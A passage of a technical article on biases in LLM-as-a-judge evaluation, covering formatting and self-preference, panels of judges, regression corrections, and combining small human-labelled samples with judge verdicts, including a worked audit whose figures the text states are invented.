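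More basically, the judges' rates and the readers' rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose that for every answer, 57% of readers prefer the markdown version. An unbiased judge that correctly predicted the majority would choose markdown on 100% of pairs, 43 points above the readers' rate. The gap is clear evidence of bias only if most readers prefer prose on some pairs and the judge still chooses markdown there. The two annotators agreed on 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce, so their choices can't show whether such pairs exist.

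But if readers are really this indifferent, a tie is usually the best verdict, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave one on these pairs. The study therefore provides some evidence that four judges give formatting more weight than readers do, but no reliable estimate of how much more. An evaluator could get a better estimate by asking a larger group of actual users to compare both versions of the same answers, with ties allowed.

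### Removing the difference in formatting

The usual corrections had limited effects in Soumik's tests. Order swapping changed the average formatting score by no more than 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but a judge that never ties and scores 0.60 still chooses markdown in 80% of pairs. Adding a rubric and order swapping to the reasoning raised the scores again, to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.73 for Claude, which is higher than Claude's score with the plain prompt.

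Soumik recommends either telling the judge to ignore formatting or giving both answers the same formatting before judging, but he tested neither. The second option is more certain to work because it removes the formatting differences that could bias the judge.

The simplest way to equalise the formatting is to strip it from both answers. A script that searches for markdown symbols can make mistakes because markdown has several variants. *MDEval* avoids this by converting the text to HTML, which tags each heading and list explicitly. The benchmark extracts these tags to measure structure, but an evaluator could discard them and keep the text.

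Stripping formatting can also damage an answer. A table becomes a run of numbers without columns, and Python code changes meaning if it loses its indentation, so the script should leave code alone. Bullet points are often sentence fragments, which are easy to scan in a list but awkward in a paragraph. A judge might then prefer an answer that was originally written as prose, in which case the correction would replace one formatting bias with another.

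The evaluator can instead have a language model rewrite both answers in markdown. *MDEval* does this and tells the model to keep the content the same if possible. Rewriting preserves tables and lists, but the model may correct a mistake or drop a detail, so someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

With either method, a model gets no credit for choosing a helpful layout. This doesn't matter if the answers will go to a program or a voice assistant. For a chat product, the evaluator can judge content on the stripped answers and test layout separately with readers.

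### Estimating the preference and subtracting it

A regression corrects the results afterwards, without changing the answers. Chatbot Arena's style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the differences between two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Chatbot Arena uses this to correct for the preferences of human voters, but the same calculation works on a judge's verdicts.

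The difficulty is that verdicts alone don't show how much of an answer's success comes from its formatting. Let θ be an answer's quality, let x be 1 if it uses markdown and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the judge's preference for markdown. If b is the slot effect, the log-odds that answer *i* beats answer *j* when *i* comes first are:

θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

Adding 1 to the quality of every markdown answer and subtracting 1 from c doesn't change the verdict the model predicts for any pair. If both answers use markdown, the extra quality cancels. If only one does, the smaller c offsets its extra quality. If neither does, nothing changes.

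Suppose a markdown answer beats a prose answer with log-odds of 1.0 after the evaluator has removed the slot effect. A judge with no formatting bias might also prefer the markdown answer by 1.0. That judge might instead rate the answers equal, which would make the formatting preference 1.0, or prefer the prose answer by 1.0, which would make it 2.0. The log-odds alone can't distinguish these cases. Cai and colleagues cite this result to explain why their order term doesn't have the same problem. An answer can appear in either slot, but its formatting is fixed.

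More comparisons don't help separate a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues used 48 collections of real verdicts, setting the bias coefficient to a range of values and re-estimating the answers' qualities each time. Every value fitted the verdicts equally well, even in collections with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Their test concerned wordy elaboration, but the algebra is the same for any fixed feature of an answer.

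Software will usually return an estimate anyway, because the fitting procedure includes a penalty or prior that favours some explanations over others. In Xu and colleagues' model, the prior amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to the feature. If that assumption is right, the correction removes bias, but otherwise it removes real differences in quality. In their simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

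Results on real data are mixed. On LLMBar pairs where the wrong answer responds to a similar instruction, correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. On the Natural pairs, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. The researchers used the correct labels to fit this correction, so it relied on information that an evaluator with only verdicts wouldn't have.

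In SummEval, longer news summaries tend to be better. After a correction for length that didn't use the labels, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. A similar loss on Nectar, a set of ranked chat answers, is harder to interpret because GPT-4 produced the rankings. GPT-4 favors detailed answers, so the labels may have the same bias that the correction removed.

Style control avoids this algebraic problem by estimating one strength for each model instead of one for each answer. A model uses markdown on some questions and not on others, so the regression can compare the model's results with and without markdown. This replaces the assumption about quality with the assumption that a model's markdown answers are as good, relative to the competition, as its plain ones. A model that uses tables mainly where they help would violate this assumption, and the regression would count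 part of the improvement as bias.

Xu and colleagues' most reliable solution is to include two versions of the same content. When the judge compares them, the quality terms cancel, leaving only the bias coefficient c and the slot effect, and swapping the order removes the slot effect. In their largest test, the data from this design made some values of c much more plausible than others. Soumik's markdown and prose pairs use the same principle to measure how strongly a judge responds to formatting, but readers' judgments are needed to determine how much of that response is unjustified.

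### Measuring self-preference

A judge's high win rate for its own answers may be deserved, and comparing paired versions of the same content can't isolate the effect of authorship. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the judges were biased toward their own answers.

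Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena to account for answer quality. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its own answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other model's (118 of 278). The difference, 0.52, is GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight judges tested.

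This measure can give a high score to a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and one vote in ten goes to the worse answer. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs and the other answer in 140, but 95 of those 140 votes are mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with people on 855 of the 860 pairs (99%) and on only 45 of the 140 (32%), for a score of 0.67. The error rate is realistic, because two such voters would agree 82% of the time, almost the same as the 81% on MT-Bench without ties. GPT-4's score alone therefore doesn't show self-preference.

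A better approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the models' names. The measure of self-preference is:

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

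A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher. An answer moves up one place for each additional competitor it beats, so this equals 17 percentage points of win rate against seven competitors. The table gives each model's win rate according to its own rankings and according to the other seven judges. The other judges' figures were calculated from the paper's average ranks.

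| Model | Win rate by its own rankings | Win rate by the other judges' rankings | Places higher in its own rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50% | 0.65 |
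| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 14% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answers almost every time, but the other judges mostly agreed with it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of self-preference, because it ranked its own answers above nearly 90% of competitors while the other judges ranked them near the middle. Comparing raw scores instead of ranks would have been misleading, because a judge can score its own answers low and still rank them high if it scores competitors strictly too. GPT-5.6 Terra did this, scoring its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did but still placing them above almost every competitor.

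The effect was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, where models ranked their own conversations about 0.6 places higher on average. Conversation length made no clear difference.

Careless judging could explain some of the smaller effects. A judge that ranked the eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked the two Qwen models' answers at about 6.6 and 7.0, so carelessness alone would move them up toward 4.5 when each Qwen model judged its own. Carelessness can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5, whose answers the others ranked at about 2.0, because random ranking would move them down. It also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 when the others ranked them at about 4.7.

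*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by keeping the judge fixed and changing the answer. For questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than a competitor, the study measured how often the judge preferred its own worse answer and how often it preferred an equally unsuccessful answer by another model. It counted only the difference between these two rates as self-preference.

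For example, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 62% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, and subtracting that rate leaves 19 points of self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction reduces 35.5% to 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues report that this control accounts for about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, and that about half of the results lose statistical significance.

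The 90% figure understates self-preference for some judges. The earlier methods count every vote a judge casts for its own worse answer, so a judge that guessed at random would score about 50% even with no self-preference. The average also includes negative results, such as GPT-4's on news summaries, which offset the positive ones. Llama 3.3 70B still had 23 points of self-preference on MMLU. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so their biases could affect the results.

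Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate because their answers were better. They used tasks with objectively correct answers. But when stronger models answered incorrectly, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own wrong answer. A judge with a low error rate can therefore still be strongly biased on the questions it gets wrong, where the evaluator most needs its judgment to be right.

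### Why a model might favour its own answers

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by measuring each answer's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives its tokens higher probabilities. A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gives each successive token a probability of 1/4, and 2 if it gives each a probability of 1/2. Models usually assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other models' text.

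The researchers grouped Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was similar, it mattered little whether these models had written one of the answers themselves. This suggests they responded to familiar text rather than recognising their own. Newer Llama models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

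The main gap in this evidence is that the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score. They also didn't change an answer's perplexity to see whether the verdict changed. Predictable text may differ in other ways, such as clarity, although comparing the judges with people accounts for some of these differences.

Ansari and colleagues' results fit the familiarity explanation, since self-preference appeared even though the judges saw no names. But a model also tends to favor the same claims when it answers and when it judges. If GPT-5.6 Sol favors a particular drug as the best treatment, it is likely to recommend that drug in its answer and to reward the same recommendation when judging. Its judgment could be correct when the other seven judges are wrong. The physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete, so the study can't show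 which rankings are closest to expert opinion.

A preference for formatting can also look like self-preference. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some models that use extensive headings and bold text and others that use little more than simple lists. A judge that favours markdown will favour its own answers over a plainer competitor's, even if it has no bias toward its own work. Comparing how several judges rate the same answer helps, because a preference they all share cancels out in the difference between their ratings.

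### Outside judges and disguised answers

Hiding the authors' names is easy but does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The rubric also made little difference. Self-preference was 1.22 places with it and 1.26 without it. According to the same paper, Pombal and colleagues found in 2026 that self-preference persists even when a rubric consists of objective yes-or-no questions.

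Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects on self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for judging errors, they found that the benefit was inconsistent and that Qwen models tended to favour their own answers more after reasoning. Some of the improvement Chen and colleagues found may have come from better judging in general.

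Rewriting the answers removes some of the clues in their style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that text style affects self-preference and that changing the style can reduce it. Roytburg and colleagues repeated an experiment in which Mahbub and Feng replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to reading questions. In the repeat, two of the three judges preferred their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers, so rewriting had little self-preference to remove.

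If an evaluator rewrites answers, the same model should rewrite both, and it should come from a different family than the judge and the models being compared. Otherwise the rewriting may make one answer more familiar to the judge. Rewriting also hides real differences in how well the models write, and it can't remove a shared belief about which treatment is best.

Using an outside judge is simpler, but the judge should come from a different model family, not just be a different model. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's verdicts on its own answers. Combined with the 1.22 figure, it implies that a model ranked its own answer about 1.39 places higher than judges from other families did, and the answer from the other model in its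 family about 1.16 places higher. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra may therefore remove little of the bias.

A judge can still be biased when it compares answers from other developers' models. If familiarity causes self-preference, the judge will also favour a model that writes like it does. *Beyond the Surface* names the judge's later training data as another influence, so judges trained on similar data may have similar biases even if different companies built them.

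### Panels of judges

A panel combines verdicts from several judges, usually by averaging or majority vote. It works best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting strengthens a bias that the judges share. If each of the three chooses markdown over equally good prose 80% of the time, the majority will choose it 89.6% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores doesn't strengthen the bias in this way, but it doesn't cancel it either. The formatting scores of Soumik's five judges average +0.53, and a panel of the two Gemini models and Claude would average +0.72. Adding more judges makes these averages more precise but doesn't bring them closer to zero.

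A mixed panel is more promising against self-preference, because each judge favours different answers. If an evaluator averaged the win rates from Ansari and colleagues' eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on its own answers would add about 5 points to its win rate, compared with 42 points if it were the only judge. But the panel would be unfair to models from families with no judge on it. Judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each give their own family's models some help, while a Qwen model would get none. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out any judge from the same family as either model being compared.

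Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, but didn't test whether these reduce self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on answers that it finds especially predictable, but didn't test this either. *Judging the Judges* cites work by Verga and colleagues (2024) showing that diverse panels improve reliability. A reliable panel can still be biased, however, because judges that all favour markdown can consistently agree with one another.

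*Judging the Judges* (Ma et al., 2025) found that adding perspectives in systems where several judges interact can amplify some biases. This could happen if one judge argues persuasively for the better-formatted answer during discussion and the others adopt its reasons, making their verdicts no longer independent. Discussion could also help if one judge notices a factual error that the others missed. To find out which effect is larger, an evaluator can record each judge's verdict before and after the discussion, then compare the two sets on pairs with known correct answers and on matched markdown and prose pairs.

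## Choosing corrections and checking them against human labels

An evaluator rarely needs every correction. Which ones are worth their cost depends mainly on what the verdicts are for.

### Starting from the use

| Use | Ties | Most damaging bias | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking many models | Acceptable, as half a win each | Length, formatting or self-preference | Balanced random order, plus a sample of pairs in both orders |
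| Deciding between two versions of a model | Risky, because they can hide an improvement | Whatever favours the feature that changed, often length or formatting | Both orders, with averaged scores or probabilities |
| Labelling training pairs | Discard them or use graded labels | Length or formatting, because the trained model learns it | Both orders, or balanced random order for very large sets |

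When each model's answers appear first equally often, a preference for long answers distorts a ranking more than position bias does, because it helps the same wordy model in every comparison.

Two versions of one model usually give similar answers, and averaging over both orders keeps the small preferences that the tie rule would lose. The evaluator should then look at what changed between the versions. If the new one writes twice as much, length bias could decide the result. Self-preference matters less here because both versions belong to the same family, although neither should be the judge.

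Soumik's *Judging the Judges* gives a rule for choosing a correction based on the type of task, the judge and the budget. For adversarial or high-stakes work, it recommends a step-by-step reasoning prompt with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. But Llama with that prompt was 13 points less accurate on LLMBar than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the plain prompt. The rule seems to favour judges that improved with the correction, even when other judges were more accurate to begin with. Evaluators should compare judges by their final accuracy rather than by how much a correction improved them.

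### How combined corrections interact

Soumik's combined strategy puts a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, runs it with the answers in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined | MT-Bench ties, swap only | MT-Bench ties, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 14% | 16% |
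| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 17% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 13% | 16% |

The gains for Claude and Flash on MT-Bench remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. Llama's loss on LLMBar, where every tie counts as an error, also remains significant.

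Adding up the separate effects of the swap, the rubric and the reasoning predicts the combined result to within 2 points on MT-Bench and 5 on LLMBar. For Llama on LLMBar, the reasoning helped, but the swap and the rubric each lowered the score. An evaluator who tests only all three together can't tell which ones to keep.

Claude's ties show a clearer interaction. With the plain prompt, Claude declared 98 ties in one order, and swapping raised this by 33 to 131. With the reasoning prompt, it declared only 14 in one order, and the combined strategy produced 50, which is 36 more. Claude therefore seems to have flipped about as often as before but declared fewer ties itself, whereas Soumik attributes the fall in ties to fewer flips. Single-order results for the combined prompt would settle the question, but he did not report them.

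Better agreement can also come with a stronger bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people, but also its scores for formatting and padding. If a new version of a model writes longer answers with more headings, the configuration that agrees best with people on MT-Bench could still favour that version unfairly.

The average can stay the same even when many verdicts change. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the combined strategy corrected 42 verdicts and made 39 correct ones wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) found a larger hidden loss in prompts for applications rather than judges. On a task that required cited sources, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 26 of 30 test cases before general rules were added to the user's prompt and 9 afterward. An evaluator should therefore rerun all the bias tests after each addition to a judge's prompt, including those for biases that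 the addition wasn't meant to affect.

### Why human labels are still necessary

Neither balancing the order of the answers nor collecting more verdicts makes a judge agree with people. If a judge picks the worse model 55% of the time because it is biased toward that model's style, 10,000 verdicts will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) took 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference and looked for the smallest sample that gave the same winner as the full set of human votes in at least 95% of repeated draws. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while 8 pairs required 50 or more human votes. But Sonnet failed at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the win rate from the judge's verdicts was on the wrong side of 50% or too close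 to it. Haiku did better than the larger Opus, so an evaluator can't assume that the most capable model is the best judge.

Human labels can replace doubtful verdicts or measure how often the judge is right, but these two uses require different samples. To replace doubtful verdicts, the evaluator should pick the pairs on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 by sending people the pairs with the most divided verdicts. This raised ChatGPT's agreement with the human majority from 58.7% to 71.3%, a gain about as large as GPT-4's.

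They also used ChatGPT to compare ways of choosing the pairs. Picking pairs with divided verdicts worked better than picking at random, and six verdicts spread across both orders identified those pairs better than six in one order. Both judges' final figures are close to those of the individual annotators, who matched the majority on 68.8% to 76.3% of pairs. But each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority, which makes the annotators look more reliable than they were.

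An evaluator can't use pairs picked this way to measure the judge's overall accuracy, because they are the ones it most often gets wrong. Measuring it requires a random sample, or one in which the evaluator knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

### Combining a small human sample with many verdicts

With a random sample of human labels, the evaluator can correct the judge's win rate directly:

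corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all questions + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the labelled questions)

If the judge gives a model a 60% win rate overall, but gives it 58% on the labelled questions where people give it 54%, the judge's figure is 4 points too high on those questions, and the corrected overall figure is 56%. This removes the judge's average error, whether it comes from length, formatting or something else. It corrects only the overall figure, so individual verdicts may still be wrong.

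The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from the human sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled calibration set to compute a bias-corrected estimate and its intervals, and shows that dividing the labels well between types of response can narrow the intervals. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a similar design in which the judge rates everything and people rate a subsample. Kim shows how to choose both sample sizes for a desired statistical power, and recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of case where the judge's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings.

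The judge saves less human labeling than one might expect. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the savings become practically useful when the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's reaches about 0.4. At that level, each human label combined with the judge's ratings is as informative as about 1.5 human labels alone. At 0.6, it is as informative as about 2.3.

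For pairs without ties, these thresholds can be converted to agreement rates. If the two answers win equally often and the judge's errors are symmetrical, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A squared correlation of 0.4 then requires about 82% agreement, and 0.6 requires about 89%. With a judge at the lower threshold, 200 human labels would give an estimate as precise as 300 human labels alone.

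### Fitting the judges' shared ranking to people

When an evaluator ranks many models, several judges may agree on much of the order. *DIAL*, by Cai and colleagues, uses this to reduce the number of human comparisons. After removing each judge's slot effect with an order term, it describes the strengths that judge *k* gives the models as:

strengths from judge *k* = γₖ × μ + departures

Here μ is the set of strengths that all 21 judges share, and γₖ measures how closely a judge follows it. The departures are patterns of disagreement, such as some judges favouring one group of models while others favour another.

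The simplest version then assumes that human strengths equal *c* × μ and uses human comparisons to estimate *c*. A ranking of 20 models from human comparisons alone needs 19 numbers, while this needs one. For large samples, Cai and colleagues show that the expected extra prediction error, measured as log loss per comparison, is approximately:

human comparisons alone: 19 / (2*n*)

shared ranking fitted to people: 1 / (2*n*) + Δ

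The number of human comparisons is *n*, and Δ is the error that remains because people don't fully share the judges' ranking. The shared ranking predicts better when Δ is below 9/*n*. That limit is 0.045 with 200 comparisons and 0.0028 with 3,200. When the evaluator has more human data, a smaller disagreement between judges and people is enough to make the shared ranking predict worse.

In this version, the human comparisons are used only to choose a positive number that multiplies every strength. This changes how confident the predictions are, but the order of the models still comes entirely from the judges. An adaptive version also uses the human comparisons to adjust μ. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each setting would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

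The researchers tested both versions on Chatbot Arena votes for 20 models. Both matched a held-out human ranking well even with few labels. Human comparisons alone needed at least 800 labels to give a usable estimate in every test split, because a model that wins or loses all its comparisons has no finite estimated strength. With 800 or more labels, the advantage over human comparisons alone was smaller. A rival method that also combined human votes with the judges' shared ranking raised the rank correlation by 0.017 to 0.056 over human votes alone, which means it put about two to five more of the 190 pairs of models in the right order. Its correlation stayed within 0.013 of the adaptive version's.

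The test was also fairly easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker 2023 chatbots and the researchers dropped the 30% of records that people had labelled as ties or as two bad answers. Ranking today's closely matched models may be harder.

Calibration fails when people's preferences fall outside what the fitted judges have in common. In a simulation where people partly followed one of the patterns on which judges disagreed, the simplest version stopped improving no matter how many human comparisons it received. The adaptive version improved but still couldn't represent the missing pattern. Adding that pattern to the model raised the rank correlation from 0.83–0.94 to 0.93–0.97. If people value something that no judge rewards, there is no such pattern to add, and only human comparisons can reveal the preference.

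A similar mismatch appeared in the real data. About 11% of the Chatbot Arena prompts were not in English. A statistical test using all the available labels for these prompts rejected the judges' overall shared ranking in every usable split. The test never rejected the shared ranking that Cai and colleagues estimated from those prompts alone. An evaluator with users in several languages should check each language separately before relying on a pooled ranking.

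### An audit of 400 labelled pairs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its support assistant is better than the old one. It has both versions' answers to 4,000 user questions. The judge has been comparing each pair of answers in a single call, in random order, with each version shown first in half the pairs. It has been reading the answers in their original markdown, but the product converts them to plain text before users see them. The numbers in this example are invented.

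**Human labels.** People read 400 randomly chosen pairs in plain text, without knowing which version wrote which answer. They prefer the new version on 180 pairs and the old one on 140, and call 80 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the new version's win rate is 55%. A second person labels 100 of the pairs again and agrees on 66 of them, so 66% agreement is a realistic standard for the judge.

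The auditor runs the 400 pairs in both orders, which takes 800 calls. The judge is consistent on 300 pairs and flips on 100, favoring the first slot in 70 and the second in 30. Its net preference for the first slot is therefore 40 of 400 pairs, or 10 percentage points.

**Length and formatting.** The auditor builds 50 padded pairs, 25 truncated pairs and 50 pairs that match markdown against prose, then runs each pair in both orders, for another 250 calls. The judge picks the padded answer in 56 of 100 calls, which could easily be chance, and the full answer over the truncated one in 48 of 50. It picks markdown over prose in 82 of 100 calls, a score of +0.64. The new version uses far more markdown than the old one.

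To correct for bias, the auditor converts both answers to plain text and has the judge score them from 1 to 10 in each order, without giving both the same score. The auditor then averages each answer's two scores and counts equal averages as a tie. When the auditor reruns the constructed pairs, the formatting score is +0.06 and the length results change little. The judge still changes its preference when the order is swapped on 92 of the 400 labelled pairs, but averaging turns 52 of those into ties and finds a winner on the other 40.

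The auditor chose this correction without looking at the human labels, so those labels are still a fair test of it. If someone tries 20 configurations on the same labels and keeps the best, its score will probably be too high, so the final figure should come from a fresh sample.

| Result on the 400 labelled pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 232 (58.0%) | 260 (65.0%) |
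| Agreement on the 320 pairs where people chose a winner | 232 (72.5%) | 240 (75.0%) |
| Agreement on the 80 pairs that people called ties | 0 | 20 (25.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| New version's win rate, according to the judge | 62.0% | 57.5% |

The correction made 58 wrong verdicts right and 30 right ones wrong, a net gain of 28. The standard error of a difference between two methods tested on the same pairs is:

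√(58 + 30 − 28²/400) / 400 = 2.3 percentage points

The gain is 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 11.5. But 20 of the 28 extra matches are ties. On the pairs where people chose a winner, the gain is only 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 7.5, so the audit doesn't show that the judge has become better at choosing winners.

The auditor runs the corrected judge on the other 3,600 questions, and the new version's win rate over all 4,000 is 58.5%. On the labelled pairs, the win rate was 2.5 points higher with the judge's verdicts than with people's, so the corrected estimate is 56.0%, with an interval of 51.9% to 60.1%. An interval based only on the judge's 4,000 results would run from 57.1% to 59.9%. It is narrower because it ignores the judge's error, and it doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

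The 400 human labels alone give an interval of 50.6% to 59.4%, so adding the judge made the estimate only slightly more precise. The gain is small because the squared correlation between the judge's results and people's is about 0.32, below the level at which a judge starts to save much human work. The new version is probably better, but the company can't tell whether it wins 53% or 59% of the time.

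Two rounds of 800 calls on the labelled pairs and two rounds of 250 on the constructed ones total 2,100 calls, and the remaining questions take 7,200 more. At the prices Soumik paid in 2025, all 9,300 calls would cost about $5 to $70, depending on the judge. The 500 human labels would take 25 hours at three minutes each, the average time in Wang and colleagues' study.

### What 400 pairs can't settle

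Soumik's estimate that 400 pairs can detect a difference of 4 to 5 points assumes that the correction changes whether the judge is right on only 40 to 50 pairs. In general, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(number of pairs that change between right and wrong) / number of pairs

With 50 changes among 400 pairs, a correction needs a true gain of 4.9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. One of his own comparisons has 95 changes, which raises the required gain to 6.8 points. The invented audit had 88 changes, so its correction needed a true gain of about 6.6 points.

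A sample of this size is too small to reliably detect a 2-point difference between two good corrections. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,300 labelled pairs if the correction changed the same share of verdicts as in the audit. The sample is also too small to estimate agreement precisely on separate topics. With 50 pairs on a topic and 65% agreement, the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

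Commey suggests at least 100 examples for an early-stage system and roughly 400 to 600 per condition to detect a 5-point difference. A sample of 400 to 600 works for pass rates around 90%, but judges often agree with people only 60% to 70% of the time. At those agreement rates, two separate samples would need about 1,300 to 1,500 pairs each. Testing both methods on the same pairs usually takes far fewer, because the difficulty of the pairs is then the same for both.

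### What to report

A report should let another evaluator repeat the test and see how much each choice affected the result. It should include the model's exact version, which is easy to overlook. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the two Gemini models through names that can later point to newer versions, so someone who repeats his experiment may unknowingly test different judges. The table shows what the company in the example should report.

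| Item | Entry for the audit |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and dates of the runs |
| Prompt | Full text, with a note that the script converts both answers to plain text |
| Order rule | Both orders, with averaged scores |
| Ties and failed calls | Equal averages count as half a win for each version; number of failed calls |
| Flip rate | 100 of 400 before the correction, 92 after, with the number toward each slot |
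| Length and formatting | Scores on the constructed pairs before and after |
| Human labels | 400 random pairs; two people agreed on 66 of the 100 labelled twice |
| Agreement | 58.0% before and 65.0% after, a gain of 7.0 points (2.5 to 11.5) |
| Agreement without human ties | 72.5% before and 75.0% after |
| Win rate | 58.5% from the judge, 56.0% after correction with human labels (51.9% to 60.1%) |
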